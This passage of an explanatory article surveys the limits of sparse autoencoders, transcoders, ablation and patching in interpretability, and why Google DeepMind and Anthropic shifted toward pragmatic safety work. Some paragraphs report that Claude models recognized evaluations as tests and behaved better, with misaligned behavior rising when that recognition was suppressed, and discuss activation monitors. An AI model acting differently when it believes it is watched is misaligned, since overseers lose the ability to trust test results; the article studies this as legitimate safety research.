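| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
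| Decoder fixed | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.60 | 0.63 |

A language model could describe the features of the dictionary with a restricted decoder almost as well as those of the fully trained one (scores of 0.88 and 0.90). In a test of how well a single feature identifies a topic or a language, even a dictionary with a fixed decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. With over 70,000 features to choose from, some will match a category by chance.

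The second row is less damaging than it looks, because these dictionaries had learned a good deal. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given feature, but turning it 37 degrees towards that feature can raise the cosine between them to about 0.6. The dictionaries with a fixed encoder or decoder are closer to a true random baseline, and they did clearly worse on both measures in the table.

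The editing scores are also limited as evidence about single features. The test trains a mask to select which features to swap, so a good score shows that some set of features contains the right information, but not that each feature is a unit of the model.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They counted a direction as found if a learned feature matched it with a cosine above 0.8. When all the directions were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, while a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. When some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the directions and the other three types found 7% to 9%, mostly the common ones.

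These vectors really were sparse sums of directions, yet most of the dictionaries failed to find even the features of the activations. The test was hard, with 32 independent directions for every dimension, and real activations may be easier or harder. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method. They did not test transcoders or crosscoders.

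### What single directions miss

An SAE feature has a single activation, but some quantities take more than one number to represent. For example, researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees and each day is 51.4 degrees further round. A feature that measures only the horizontal coordinate has a value of 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday, so distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday also requires the vertical coordinate.

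If a model represents the days of the week as seven points on a circle, an SAE can learn one feature for each day and reconstruct all seven vectors perfectly with one active feature each. But if a later layer adds three days by rotating the circle by 154 degrees, a map between the layers shows seven separate links, from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday to Friday and so on, rather than a single rotation. The rotation could still be recovered from the angles between decoder directions, but a list of active features omits it. The lookup features for addition in Haiku may have a similar cause.

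Feature dictionaries also leave an error when they represent quantities that vary continuously. If eight features are spaced evenly around a circle and only one can be active, a vector can be up to 22.5 degrees from the nearest feature's direction. The reconstruction then misses up to 15% of the vector's squared length, or up to 4% with 16 features. The missing part depends on where the vector lies between two features, so it isn't random noise, and later layers may use it.

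Language models seem to use what dictionaries leave out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Mapping the whole network requires dictionaries at many layers, which could degrade the model further. Bushnaq also warns that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model's loss take the most compute.

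This damage does not show what is missing, which could be curved structure, rare features, or small errors in many directions that add up. Attribution graphs keep the missing part as error terms, so the gap is visible but unexplained.

### The right output by another route

Even a perfect prediction of an MLP's output does not show how the MLP produced it. Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in 2025 with a toy network that computes absolute values. When one input appeared repeatedly in the training data, a transcoder learned a feature for that input, although the network had no separate mechanism for it.

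A simpler example shows why. Suppose an MLP copies two positive inputs to two outputs, with a separate neuron for each. In the data, usually only one input is present, at a strength of 1, but one common phrase contains both. A faithful transcoder has two features and uses both on the phrase, for a total activation of 2. Another transcoder has three:

- Feature 1 has the encoder direction (1, −1) and a threshold of 0.5, and writes (1, 0).
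- Feature 2 has the encoder direction (−1, 1) and a threshold of 0.5, and writes (0, 1).
- Feature 3 has the encoder direction (0.71, 0.71) and a threshold of 1.2, and writes (0.71, 0.71).

On the common phrase, only feature 3 is active, at 1.41. The total activation is lower than 2, so a sparsity penalty favors this version.

| Input | MLP's output | Three-feature transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
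| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1), the common phrase | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (1.2, 1), not in the data | (1.2, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) |

The two agree on all the data, but a graph for the common phrase would show the first input contributing to the second output, which never happens in the MLP. A small change to the first input exposes this error, but removing the input entirely would not, because both give (0, 1) on what remains. This is the reason for comparing Jacobians, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for public transcoders.

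The sparsity penalty encouraged a related error in the cross-layer transcoders that turned several steps into one.

### When removing a feature misleads

Ablation can settle the opening example, but only because C simply adds up what it receives. Suppose instead that

C = ReLU(A) + ReLU(B − A).

When A and B are both 3, C is 3 + 0 = 3. Removing only A gives 0 + 3 = 3, and removing only B gives 3 + 0 = 3, but removing both lowers C to 0. Removing one feature at a time therefore doesn't show that C depends on them.

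Real networks behave similarly. When one part stops working, later parts partly make up for it, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose an early attention head adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later head adds 3 only when the score is still low. Removing the early head lowers the score from 4 to 3, so its measured effect is 1, although it contributed 4. Holding the later head fixed would give a measured effect of 4, but would put the network in a state it does not reach by itself. Both measurements are correct, but only the first includes the later head's response. Kamath and colleagues encountered this problem with "Aunt Sally".

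Removing one feature can also affect another. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a later layer detects each by taking a dot product with its direction. Subtracting 1 unit of the first feature lowers the reading for the second by 0.6. To change only the first reading, we must move the activation along (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the second feature's direction. The best direction for detecting a feature is therefore not always the best one for changing it.

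#### A false positive from patching

Patching replaces part of one run's activations with those from another run. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping in the value along one direction can change the answer even when the network does not store the relevant information along that direction.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the right answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", but no later layer uses it. The second can affect the model's answer, but it is always 0 in normal use. The activation is therefore (1, 0) on a "yes" prompt and (−1, 0) on a "no" prompt.

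Swapping the first coordinate has no effect because nothing reads it, and swapping the second has no effect because it is 0 in both runs. Swapping the component along (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two coordinate axes, does change the answer. That component is 0.71 on the "yes" prompt and −0.71 on the "no" prompt, so the swap adds −1.41 × (0.71, 0.71), or (−1, −1), to the "yes" vector. The result is (0, −1), and the answer changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0.

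The patched direction predicts the answer because of its first coordinate and controls it because of its second, but the network does not use the direction in either of the original runs. A dictionary feature could pass an intervention test for the same reason. One safeguard is to split the direction into the part that later layers read and the part they do not, then check whether the part they read varies in normal use, which it does not in this example.

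### Starting from the weights

Activations depend on the text that researchers choose, whereas the weights contain the network's whole mechanism. One proposed remedy is to decompose the weights directly. If W holds the network's weights, the aim is to write

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_n,

where each component P is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights. It also pushes the network to give the same output on each input when the components judged unnecessary for that input are removed. A component is then a piece of mechanism, such as "read A and write to C", instead of a direction in the activations.

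Because the components must add up to the real weights, the method cannot replace the network with a different one, as a transcoder can. It still uses data to decide which components are needed, though, and this can bring back the original ambiguity. Suppose C reads only A, with weights (2, 0). One decomposition has that single component. Another is

(2, 0) = (1, 1) + (1, −1).

Whenever A and B are equal, the second part contributes 3 − 3 = 0 and seems unnecessary. Both decompositions need one component per input, but the second suggests that C reads both features. To choose between them, one could penalize the total number of components, which would favor the first, or look at the weights.

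The first tests, in 2025, recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. Scale is the main difficulty, because a matrix that turns 2,000 numbers into 8,000 has 16 million weights, while the activation vector it receives has only 2,000 numbers.

Another approach is to train new language models with most weights set to zero. According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by an OpenAI researcher, this gives circuits with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. A 2022 circuit for choosing the right name to complete a sentence, a task of roughly similar complexity, had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each and left the MLPs unexplained.

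The test of the sparse circuits was also somewhat stricter, because the researchers replaced everything outside them with its average over all the pretraining text, not just over examples of the task. But these circuits come from new models, and according to the essay, neurons picked at random from those models are much harder to understand than the ones in the circuits. The approach cannot scale to the largest models, although it might help to explain part of an existing one.

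Weights can also make ordinary dictionaries more useful. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later layers predict whether it will steer the model's behavior. This is less ambitious than decomposing the whole network, but it uses information that activations at one layer do not contain.

### Why two teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) gives several technical reasons. Dictionaries leave a substantial error that shows no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes interventions hard to interpret, and features may be spread over several layers. Modern systems also sample long chains of text and call outside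 tools, so explaining one pass through the network covers less of what they do.

The team's experience with SAEs was another reason. In the first half of 2024, the team improved reconstruction at a given sparsity, but did not know how much reconstruction was enough or what a better score would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that detectors built from a few SAE features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. Results on removing knowledge from models were also poor.

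Nanda argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but that simpler tools do better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. For example, Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model often recognized that it was being tested. Subtracting a direction computed from one pair of contrasting prompts partly suppressed this recognition, and the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. SAE features did not work better than this direction.

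Anthropic's interpretability team had kept full mechanistic understanding as its main long-term aim. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that current safety work increasingly needs interpretability. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text is a less reliable way to catch bad behavior. The team also spends more time investigating why models have taken unwanted actions.

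One alternative is to translate activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output, and other methods supported these findings.

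The method has the same basic limitation as an SAE. Training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, but does not directly reward faithfulness. A description may therefore be accurate about what the vector contains without showing how later layers use it. Such a description may be enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

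Neither team claims that a full account is impossible. Nanda and colleagues call trying for one a bet among several, and say that the next researcher to join the field is likely to achieve more by working on something else. Barez and colleagues now list pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as separate research orientations with different goals.

#### The case for continuing

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares partial methods to debugging by printing a few values at a time. Each value gives a little information, but the overall picture may be misleading. Understanding the mechanism is more like using a proper debugger, which can reveal mistaken assumptions all at once. Knowing why a safety method works on present models should also make it easier to predict whether it will work on future ones.

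The essay argues that the ambitious programme's progress can be measured. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, or replace the parts that should be irrelevant if a proposed circuit is correct, and see how much performance falls. Every current method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. The essay presents this as room for improvement, though it also shows how far the programme has to go.

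A reply to the essay raises doubts about whether full understanding is possible. Models contain more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changes the answer. Settling for strong but incomplete evidence avoids this problem, but it makes the ambitious programme much more like the pragmatic one, and self-repair makes even that evidence hard to get.

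Another defence is that researchers who understand the cause of a problem may be able to correct it directly. Training the model against a detector may hide the signal it detects without fixing the problem.

Cammarata, of Goodfire, is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers may not need a second network to untangle the first. In this view, many neurons that looked polysemantic started with one job and later gained related ones. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

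These percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job, and Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis. If it is right, the choice of dictionary would matter much less, because neurons are part of the network and do not change with the dictionary's training seed. The hypothesis would also fit the finding that the transcoder features that copy neurons best match the MLP's response to small changes. But A and B in the opening example could also be neurons, and readable labels would not show which of them C uses. Cammarata therefore also proposes tracing the connections between neurons and testing explanations by experiment, with AI agents running many of the experiments.
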